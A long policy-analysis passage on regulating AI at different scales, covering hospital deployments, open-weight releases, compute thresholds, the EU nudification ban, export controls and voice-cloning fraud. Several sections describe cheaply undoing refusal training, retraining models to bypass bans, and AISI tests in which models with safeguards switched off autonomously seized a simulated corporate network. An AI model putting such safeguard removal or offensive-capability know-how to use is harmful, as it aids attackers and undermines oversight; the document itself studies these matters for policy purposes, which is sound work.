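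Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now and rules for upstream developers that take later modifications into account. They would add duties for downstream developers only if evidence of harm builds up, and sketch a test for whom to cover:

- The original model must already be subject to regulation.
- The downstream developer must have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or have another reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk.

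Anyone who met both conditions would have to register with the authorities and show either that the modified model was still safe enough or that they had reduced the risk.

The hospital with the missing blood thinner would almost certainly fall outside this scheme, because it did not set out to weaken any safeguards and had no reason to expect an unacceptable risk. If the rules covered only models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 would not meet the first condition either. Excluding the hospital seems reasonable for a scheme meant to catch people who remove safeguards from a powerful model, but it leaves the prevention of ordinary medical errors to medical law and the hospital itself.

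### Should the hospital be the main target?

For errors in care, there is a good case for putting the main duties on the hospital. It knows which tasks the model performs, sees the patients' records and can switch the model off the same day. A British commission on AI in healthcare concluded in September 2026 that AI products "perform differently in different settings" and depend on the data and people around them, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A developer in another country cannot check how its model handles one hospital's abbreviations.

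The difficulty is that testing takes time and skill. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 100 sets of notes. The chance of seeing at least one mistake in a test is:

chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of cases. With 21 cases, the chance is only 19 percent. The hospital needs about 300 cases to raise it to 95 percent. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check each one, that is 50 hours of work, and a new version of the model means doing it again. A university hospital can manage this. A rural hospital with a dozen doctors and one IT technician probably can't, and a legal duty would not give it the staff. If almost two-thirds of the deployments at China's best hospitals came with no public mention of a test, smaller ones are unlikely to do better unaided.

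Exempting small hospitals would solve the staffing problem but leave their patients with less protection. Dividing the work would be better. The company that sells or installs a medical AI system could run the large test once, on a fixed version with a fixed level of compression. A national laboratory could do the same for models that nobody sells. Each hospital would then check a few dozen local cases for serious problems, keep logs and report errors. A hospital that wanted to retrain the model or give it a new task would run the full test itself.

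The *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, record a proposal to accredit healthcare providers that show a high level of "AI readiness" and give them earlier access to new systems. Small hospitals might wait longer for the newest tools, but they would learn from problems that better-staffed hospitals had already found. The plan would work less well for open-weight models, because a hospital can download one without asking anybody. Inspectors would have to ask which models a hospital runs and what it uses them for, as they already ask about its medicines and equipment.

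## Models on phones, laptops and home computers

Inspectors can ask a hospital which models it runs, but nobody inspects people's home computers. Once a model's weights are on a personal device, the owner can use and change the model without the developer or any regulator knowing.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

DeepNude, a 2019 app, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Puri reports that people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. After the original code repository shut down, several other download sites appeared, and copies are still in circulation. If DeepNude had run only on its developer's servers, the developer could have ended it by switching them off.

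Owners can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost for a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

The developer also loses track of the copies. People can compress, retrain and rename a model or build it into other products, so even an honest user may not know where the model came from.

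For a downloadable model, the last moment when one company controls every copy is just before it publishes the weights.

### What developers can do before release

The most useful safety test measures what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. The developer retrains its model to stop refusing harmful requests, connects it to the tools an attacker would use and tests it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models. Since the developer cannot add a filter after publishing the weights, it needs a wider safety margin than a cloud provider.

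Developers can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it looked for misuse. A developer today could first offer a model through its service, give security teams early access and publish the weights some months later. If the model is good at finding flaws in web browsers, the browser makers would have time to fix them.

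A staged release fails if the weights leak. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download.

A third option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts related to biological threats from the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put into the prompt. Filtering probably works best for specialised knowledge. Hacking would be much harder to filter out because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

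### How much computing power misuse needs

If a dangerous model gets out, a government might still hope to limit the computing power available to criminals. Puri used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to test how much computing power criminals would need.

He started from real cases of fraud, disinformation and image abuse. These included a 2015 email fraud that cost a company more than $46 million and a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. For each case, he estimated how many messages, images or seconds of speech a model would have to produce. He then measured the computing work for each kind of output on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran many simulations with different model sizes and amounts of output. To allow for uncertainty, he extended the ranges tenfold at both ends.

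A single V100 or M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, could meet most of the estimates. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimate for every case, and Puri notes that such a system costs only thousands of dollars second-hand.

The Brexit case shows how small these amounts are. At the top of Puri's range, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, the writing takes:

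2 × 30 billion × 100,000 × 100 = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, rated at about 330 trillion operations a second, could perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations in half an hour at full speed. The EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 17 million times higher.

### Why a lower compute limit would hit legitimate users

Puri also estimated the computing work behind five ordinary uses of AI.

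| Legitimate use | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Checking a day's email for fraud at a 1,000-person company | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1 million–10 million |

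He concludes that these uses need more compute than the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt business and research first. The compute for the protein study would be enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

The ranking is less clear than Puri suggests. The same calculation for the Brexit case gives between 10,000 and 600,000 trillion operations, which is more than the table shows for the call centre or the email checks. The email figure also seems to be about 12 times too low, because a thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens in total, but Puri used 800,000.

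His policy conclusion still holds despite these problems. Any limit that stopped the Brexit campaign would have to restrict half an hour of computing on a gaming graphics card, and it would certainly affect the protein researchers.

The simulations also assume that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns. Puri admits this is not fully proven, but cites research in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The simulations count only computing power, but a fraudster also needs victims' details and a way to collect the money, and the email simulation assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's accounts. Banks and email companies may be able to stop a fraud at those points, whatever model the fraudster used.

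Compute limits could still restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance, as Puri accepts. They do much less to restrain fraud or influence campaigns that can succeed on a modest scale.

### Chips on sale in shops

US export restrictions on a chip depend on its speed and on whether its maker designs or markets it for data centres. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 330 × 16 = 5,280. That is just above the 4,800 limit for a full exemption, so the card falls under the lighter restrictions for faster consumer chips.

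Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card for China that scores just under the 4,800 limit. It has the same 24 GB of memory as the original and reads it at the same speed, so it should run the same models almost as well for a single user. The limit has more effect on training models.

Buyers can also combine many weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls rely on someone being able to prevent this, but do not provide a way to do it. The controls apply only to exports, so they do not affect a customer in an American shop.

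A government could go further and license the sale of gaming graphics cards for home use. It would have to deal with millions of people who mostly want to play games, and cards already in homes would keep working for years. Apple's laptop chips can also run capable models, so the government would have to license ordinary laptops too.

### App stores and operating systems

Many people who can't set up a model themselves can use an app. Solaiman and colleagues point out that simple apps built on image models have enabled sexual deepfakes by and of minors. Removing such an app from a store leaves the model's weights in circulation, but it puts them out of reach of teenagers who won't install the software themselves.

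App stores suit this task because they already review apps and can remove them. They have more trouble with general-purpose apps, since a program that loads any open-weight model can summarise a letter or write a threat, depending on how its owner uses it. People can also install programs without a store on Windows and macOS, and on Android with a few extra steps.

An operating system could in theory search a device for banned models by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list of theirs. But quantising or retraining a model changes its fingerprint, so anyone who wanted to avoid detection easily could. Everyone else would still have a program permanently searching their private files.

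### Sites that host weights

Sites such as Hugging Face can delete models built for illegal purposes and ask users to identify themselves before downloading risky ones, without looking at anyone's device. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for a legal duty of care for companies that host deepfake tools, as well as for app stores, payment companies and the firms that register web addresses.

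Checks by model-hosting sites are most useful early, while few copies of a model exist. Later, someone turned away by one site can try a site in another country or get the file from a friend. Download records also have limited value, because they show who downloaded a model but not what that person did with it. A site can recognise a model that advertises an illegal use, but a general image model with an innocent name is much harder to judge.

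### The EU ban on nudification apps

A European Union rule now tests several of these targets at once. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions, which differ for the companies that supply a system and the people who use it.

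| Who | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Company that sells an app made for this purpose | Yes |
| Company that offers a general image generator | Yes, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without major technical changes, and the safeguards are inadequate |
| Business that deliberately uses a lawful generator to make such images | Yes |
| Private person who does the same at home | Apparently not, though criminal law may apply |

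The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, refusal training and output filters. It says companies that keep control of their systems, for example by offering them through a website, are expected to do more because they can follow up misuse. For open-source releases, it says that what a developer can reasonably do afterwards depends on how it distributed the system.

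An open-source licence does not exempt a system from the AI Act's ban, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the Act defines supplying a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The ban therefore covers a company that gives away a nudification model to attract customers, but may not cover a hobbyist who uploads one with no commercial aim.

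National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a small app company with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

The Commission is also putting pressure on the companies that lead users to the apps. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it used its powers under the Digital Services Act on the first day of the ban to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

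Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but progress may be slow. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm happens on small sites, often outside the EU, while the strongest EU duties fall on the largest platforms.

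Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The results linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members were online at the time, and 22 members appeared on pages that advertised AI tools next to their biography or portrait. The researchers wanted the ban to cover those pages as well as the misuse of open-weight models.

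### Enforcing the ban against software run at home

Suppose a man downloads a general image model, retrains it on his laptop and makes a fake nude of a colleague. No provider can block the request or report him. If he had to make major technical changes to the model to get the image, its developer has probably not broken the ban.

The man probably has not broken it either. The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and its definition of a deployer excludes them. His use may no longer be purely personal once he posts the image online. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines for the ban, which are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

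Criminal law can apply to him in other ways. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing such an image when this is likely to cause serious harm. Blackmail is a crime whether the image is real or fake. Possessing child sexual abuse material is generally a crime too, so the police do not have to prove that anyone shared it.

The police still need a reason to look, and while the image stays on the laptop, nobody else may know it exists. If the man sends it to someone, the colleague can report him and the police can seize the computer, where the model and its saved images may serve as evidence. By then the colleague has already been harmed. Catching him earlier would require monitoring what everyone does on their own computers, a far greater intrusion than the ban itself.

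The ban can therefore limit easy access more than it can stop determined individuals. Most of its benefit will probably come from shutting down apps and websites that anyone can use within a minute.

The AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated images in a form that software can detect. This may help platforms recognise images from commercial tools, but people who run open software at home can often switch the marking off.

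### The American report on Chinese models

Governments also disagree about whether they want open-weight models to spread. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models to telecommunications equipment from China's Huawei, which American networks bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace.

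Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so their use of the models would not appear in sales figures.

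The comparison with Huawei is more apt for the cost of replacement than for the risk of spying. The committees accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data being sent to China. They worry more about behaviour that ordinary tests might miss and about how attackers could use the models. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

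The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want American companies to publish competitive open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report as a warning to American firms against building Chinese models into their systems. The government can enforce a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work because it can make contractors list the software they use. The ban would not affect someone who runs Qwen on a laptop, but more American open-weight models would give that person more choice.

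### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export-control list. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

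AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not giving foreign users access to one over the internet. A Chinese company could answer an American customer's questions from a data centre in Shanghai, but might need a licence to install the same model on a server in Singapore. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. That distinction makes sense for a government that wants to be able to cut off foreign users later.

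Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or scientific papers, would be exempt, so existing downloads of Qwen or Kimi K3 would stay legal to share. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, which the Chinese government could use to stop a model before its first release. But the government has encouraged developers to build an open-source ecosystem with international influence.

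The United States, by contrast, dropped its export classification for model weights in November, which leaves American developers freer to publish models.

### The case for open and local models

Local models offer individuals and small businesses the same privacy, offline use and stable versions that draw hospitals to them. A lawyer on a train, for example, can search a client's files without an outside company reading them. Open weights also make hosts compete on price, because several can offer the same model and customers can switch between them.

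Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its internal workings and repeat an old experiment exactly, whereas a cloud provider may have withdrawn the version they used. Solaiman and colleagues add that access to a model's full code helps researchers reproduce and build on earlier work.

Some supporters of open models go further and argue that restricting them would make people less safe. Fewer outsiders could look for hidden faults, and security teams that aren't allowed to send their code to another company would lose a useful defensive tool. If everyone depended on three or four providers, one provider's mistake could affect hospitals, banks and ministries at the same time. If the United States alone stopped its developers from publishing weights, users would have even more reason to choose Chinese models, over which American regulators have less influence. The House chairs'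 complaint that there is no competitive American alternative supports this last point.

A developer can provide some of these benefits without publishing a model's weights, for example by letting selected researchers study them on secure servers and giving security teams early access to a hosted model. But the developer then chooses who can scrutinize the model, and a small hospital or a researcher in a poor country may not get access.

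The benefit of withholding a model depends on what it would add to those already available. Withholding a small chatbot protects almost nobody when people can download dozens of similar ones. Releasing the first open-weight model that can break into well-defended networks, however, gives attackers an ability they could not previously use in private. If Zhipu's model is already that capable, withholding a similar one now will do little to stop attackers, but withholding a clearly better one could still make a large difference.

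## What a rule at one scale leaves to the others

Someone turned away by a cloud service can download an open-weight model, rent chips or buy access from an illegal reseller. A rule at one scale can therefore displace use to another instead of stopping it. If enough people move, the rule may barely reduce misuse, even if every company it covers complies.

### What makes people move

Whether people move depends on what the alternative costs, how much trouble it is to set up and how well it works. For every 100 people whom a rule blocks:

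misuse prevented = 100 × (1 − share who switch × how well the alternative works)

The percentages in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Blocked use | Share who switch | Alternative's success compared with the blocked service | Misuse prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes from a one-click website | 10% | 90% | 91 |
| Fraudulent emails | 80% | 95% | 24 |
| Breaking into a well-defended network | 80% | 20% | 84 |

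Blocking the website works because most of its users won't install software themselves, and blocking the hackers works because their alternative is much weaker. The fraudsters lose little when blocked, because they are willing to switch to a small model that writes emails almost as well.

Open models are often cheaper to use than closed ones. In July, AISI compared two pairs of models on the cost of security tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker may therefore choose an open model even if no rule restricts closed ones.

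The gap in ability can change within months. In July, a joint British and American test of hacking ability gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi K3's successor matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

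When users move elsewhere, the authorities also lose information, because the provider can no longer log what those users do. Honest users leave too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused none of AISI's tasks, so it may appeal to security testers whom Fable's filters keep interrupting.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, warn that compute thresholds may also drive developers to countries with weaker rules, or towards models that need less training but are harder to understand. *Beyond Training* cites Gomes, who argues that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only displaces the risk. That seems too strong as a general claim, since forcing an attacker to use a much weaker tool still prevents some attacks.

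### When controls on use can replace controls on chips

If people can move between scales, a regulator needs to know which controls can replace one another. Ansari matched the 20 mechanisms for governing models in use against the 20 hardware mechanisms in the companion paper.

| Relationship | Inference mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same control works at either stage | 9 | Checking the identity of people who rent chips, or of people who send requests to a model |
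| The inference control depends on a hardware control | 3 | Keeping a service within one country, which requires knowing where the chips are |
| The aim is the same but the technique differs | 1 | Proving mathematically how a developer trained a model, or which model produced an answer |
| No hardware counterpart exists | 7 | Filtering a model's answers |

Ansari's "conditional substitution principle" concerns the nine controls in the top row. Applying one of them only to training gives about as much coverage as applying it only to inference, provided that two conditions hold:

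- Most of the activity that the regulator cares about takes place at the stage the rule covers.
- Developers can replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse, only to a limited extent.

When a government checks only one stage of AI development or use, the activity can move to a stage it doesn't check. If it checks the identity of customers who rent chips for large training runs, but not of those who use finished models, a developer could train a smaller model in a run too small to trigger the check, then make up for the model's size by letting it reason for longer. If it checks only people who use hosted models, a customer could collect a model's answers and use them to train a model of their own.

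Ansari concludes that hardware controls matter more when the conditions fail, because training and inference both need chips. The three inference controls that depend on hardware then matter more too, but one of them, a certificate from the chip showing how it produced an answer, may need another 5 to 10 years of research.

The principle helps identify gaps, but it does not specify how much substitution is too much. Ansari's own survey suggests that the second condition is already weak at the frontier, where developers get large gains from extra inference. To govern frontier models, a government probably has to apply controls at both stages.

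The principle is also little help with laptops. Service licences, account checks and signed records all become less effective when the user owns the machine, so Ansari turns to controls on the chips instead. But Sastry and colleagues advise exempting consumer chips from such controls. If governments follow that advice, neither set of mechanisms will cover models that run at home.

### How much time a delay gives defenders

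A rule that cannot stop an ability from spreading may still be useful if it gives defenders time. In July, AISI described the gap between closed and open models as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare. Whether the window is long enough depends on what they have to do:

time to spare = lag − time to get access − time to find and fix flaws − time to install the fixes

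Suppose software companies need one month to get access to a new model and two more to use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Their customers then take five months to install most of the fixes, for a total of eight months. Customers whose equipment is too old to fix need 18 months to replace it. The table applies these assumptions to an ability that first appeared in April 2026, as Claude Mythos Preview's did.

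| Lag | The ability spreads in | After eight months of fixes | After 18 months of replacing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | October 2026 | 2 months too late | 12 months too late |
| 12 months | April 2027 | 4 months to spare | 6 months too late |
| 22 months | February 2028 | 14 months to spare | 4 months to spare |

With a six-month lag, customers would have to install fixes in three months instead of five to finish on time. Twelve months is enough for ordinary software updates, but only the longest lag leaves time to replace old machines, which a hospital may need to do if its scanner runs on unsupported software.

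For hacking, the shortest lag is the most realistic. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model is in the three-trillion-parameter class, far too large for a home computer. But criminals can rent machines big enough to run it, so defenders shouldn't wait for a version that fits on a gaming card.

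For the delay to help, developers have to tell defenders about a dangerous ability when they discover it, even if they don't plan to release the model. Otherwise, defenders outside the company lose part of the time they could have used. Developers also have to prevent theft of the weights and illegal resale of the service, since either would give attackers the ability early.

Software companies do seem to have used the time in 2026. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to get ready for a surge of updates. By November, large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented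 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

It is less clear how quickly customers installed those fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's test on Firefox showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit this for roughly $1,000 per release. A customer who goes five months without installing a fix may therefore be in more danger than before it was published.

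Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders also have less freedom to use AI (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's server. A hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel operations, so it will want a person to approve the agent's decisions, which takes time.

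Developers may be able to lengthen the lag by weakening a model before they publish it. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, though it might have done better without the change. For open-weight models of proteins, AISI found that removing dangerous training data worked, but that further training might undo it.

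### Advanced cyberattack at each scale

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and, unlike earlier networks, contained no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
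|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI had switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, so the test does not show that a member of the public could do this with the model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other differences from a real attack. The network was small and had no real users, and nobody responded to alarms. Some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a larger budget or an expert guiding the model could have improved the results.

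The NCSC's November report concerns much less sophisticated attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

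A rule on frontier developers could require a test like AISI's before release, while one company still controls the model. It could also require strong protection for the weights. Neither requirement would affect an attacker who already has an open model.

A company that offers a model as a service has to find customers who pass their access on, such as the resellers the NCSC mentions. A reseller's account may handle requests from hundreds of strangers, so checking the account holder's identity reveals little about who is using the model. Unusual volumes of traffic and logins from many places could help the company spot a reseller.

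A cloud provider can't easily spot an attacker who rents a machine and loads an open model, and the attacker may spend very little. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost AISI about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The provider can still cut off the machine if a victim reports an attack from it.

Victims can watch their own networks for attacks even when the model runs on the attacker's computer, where nobody can monitor it. Current tools are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise as they search for weaknesses, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. Security duties for hospitals, banks and electricity companies therefore protect against attacks using models run at any scale, and seem the best response to the attacks the NCSC has seen so far.

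Those duties may not be enough against a model that can defeat Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete AISI's hardest network, so this ability does not appear to have reached open models yet. AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models continue to lag by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent will arrive between January and April 2027. Controls on OpenAI's models can give network owners until then to prepare, provided no other company publishes a similar model sooner.

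### Voice-cloning fraud

A criminal with an ordinary computer can already copy a woman's voice from a video she posted online, then use it to call her father and ask him to send £5,000 at once. In Puri's simulations, one older data-centre chip could produce enough fake content for most of the frauds and campaigns studied, so restricting larger deployments would no longer give people extra time to prepare.

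In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which offers voice cloning online, to study the security of voice AI. A company like this can ask the speaker to read a sentence aloud to prove consent, block the names of famous people, mark its recordings and keep logs for the police. These measures help against careless criminals, but free voice-cloning software on a laptop has none of them.

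The effect of a rule on online services depends on how many blocked criminals switch to other software. Suppose criminals make 1,000 such calls, 600 of them with an online service, and the service blocks 80 percent of those 600, or 480 calls. If 90 percent of the blocked criminals switch to equally good software at home, the rule prevents only 48 calls. Banks could match that by stopping about 5 percent of the payments from all 1,000 calls, assuming that every call would otherwise succeed. If only half of the blocked criminals switched, the rule would prevent 240 calls, and banks would have to stop 24 percent of the payments to match it.

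| Who acts | What they can do | Main weakness when the criminal uses a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning service | Check consent, block requests and keep logs | It never handles the recording |
| Telephone company | Block false caller numbers and suspicious mass calls | A real number or an internet call may get through |
| Bank | Question or delay an unusual payment | The victim may insist, or pay in cash |
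| Police | Trace the money and seize equipment | The criminal may be abroad |

Banks are well placed to stop this fraud because the criminal needs the money, however the voice was made. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud. British banks may also delay a payment for up to four working days if they have good reason to suspect fraud, which would give the father time to call his daughter on her usual number.

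These measures have drawbacks too. If one in every 1,000 payments is fraudulent and a bank's checks wrongly flag 1 percent of honest ones, the checks will delay about ten honest payments for each fraudulent one. Some of those payments may be for a house or an urgent bill. The checks also don't protect a victim who hands cash to a courier.

Telephone companies can act before the father hears the voice. Many American companies attach a digital signature to calls that helps confirm the caller's right to use a number. The signature makes it harder to fake the daughter's number but doesn't show whether the voice is real. Listening to calls for signs of cloning would be far more intrusive, and people who use AI voices for honest reasons, such as those who have lost their own, would trigger false alarms.

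The police usually get involved after the money has gone, but they can link many victims to one group and seize its accounts and equipment. Provider logs would help them when the group used an online service. Rules on providers therefore help against this harm, but most of the protection has to come from institutions that can act without knowing which model made the voice.

### The dispute over what governments should control

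Frazier and Reddie would start with how people use a model. They compare an expert driving a large pickup truck slowly with a teenager driving a small car at 90 miles an hour. The small car is more dangerous, and speed limits apply to both. They argue that a small model in a sensitive job can likewise do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory.

A model's suitability for a job would be judged partly by its training data. A model that learned mostly from North American hospital records may do badly in a rural African clinic, and further training may not fully correct this. Developers would disclose where their data came from, how old it was and which subjects it covered. An industry body or CAISI could then rate the model for particular uses, much as video games carry age ratings.

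This approach works for the hospital that misses a blood thinner on a patient's list. It works much less well for cyberattacks, because attackers don't declare their purpose and hacking draws on the same data as ordinary programming. The comparison with cars is also incomplete, since governments not only set speed limits but also require special licences for heavy lorries. Similarly, Frazier and Reddie would keep compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny of AI, so they disagree with defenders of thresholds mainly about what should happen next.

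Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, treats AI as a form of distributed computing, made from chips, networks, software and data that many people own. On this view, governing AI as one thing would mean controlling most of the digital economy, so governments should deal with specific uses and harms instead.

Voice-cloning fraud supports Mueller's argument, because the most useful measures concern payments and telephone calls and would also work against a human impersonator. But a government can regulate a few frontier developers without controlling all computing. GPT-6.2 Astra came from one company, which could test it, restrict it or withhold it. Even if computing is generally distributed, only a few developers may have some of the most dangerous abilities for a few months.

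*Beyond Training* summarises Alexander (2026) as arguing that efficient open-weight models have made control through a few points partly obsolete, because people no longer need a small number of cloud companies to run capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is good evidence for this. Anthropic can vet every customer for Mythos 5, but anyone who rents enough chips can now get similar hacking ability from Kimi without Anthropic's approval.

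The word "partly" matters, though, because most people will still use a model of this size through a hosting company. Rules on those companies can limit large-scale use even when they cannot stop a determined attacker. Alexander's argument will be stronger if models with the same abilities become small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

Defenders of compute governance, including Sastry, Heim and their co-authors, reply that the largest developers are likely to discover the most dangerous new abilities first. The evidence on hacking supports them so far. Closed models made the big jump in April, open models reached the June frontier level in November, and OpenAI's models have since moved ahead again. If governments wait until an ability reaches ordinary users, they miss the chance to act while only a few companies have it.

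This defence would weaken if small specialised models, such as those used in biology, became as dangerous as the largest general ones. It would also weaken if defenders could do little with the time they gained, as with a new pathogen that needs a vaccine.
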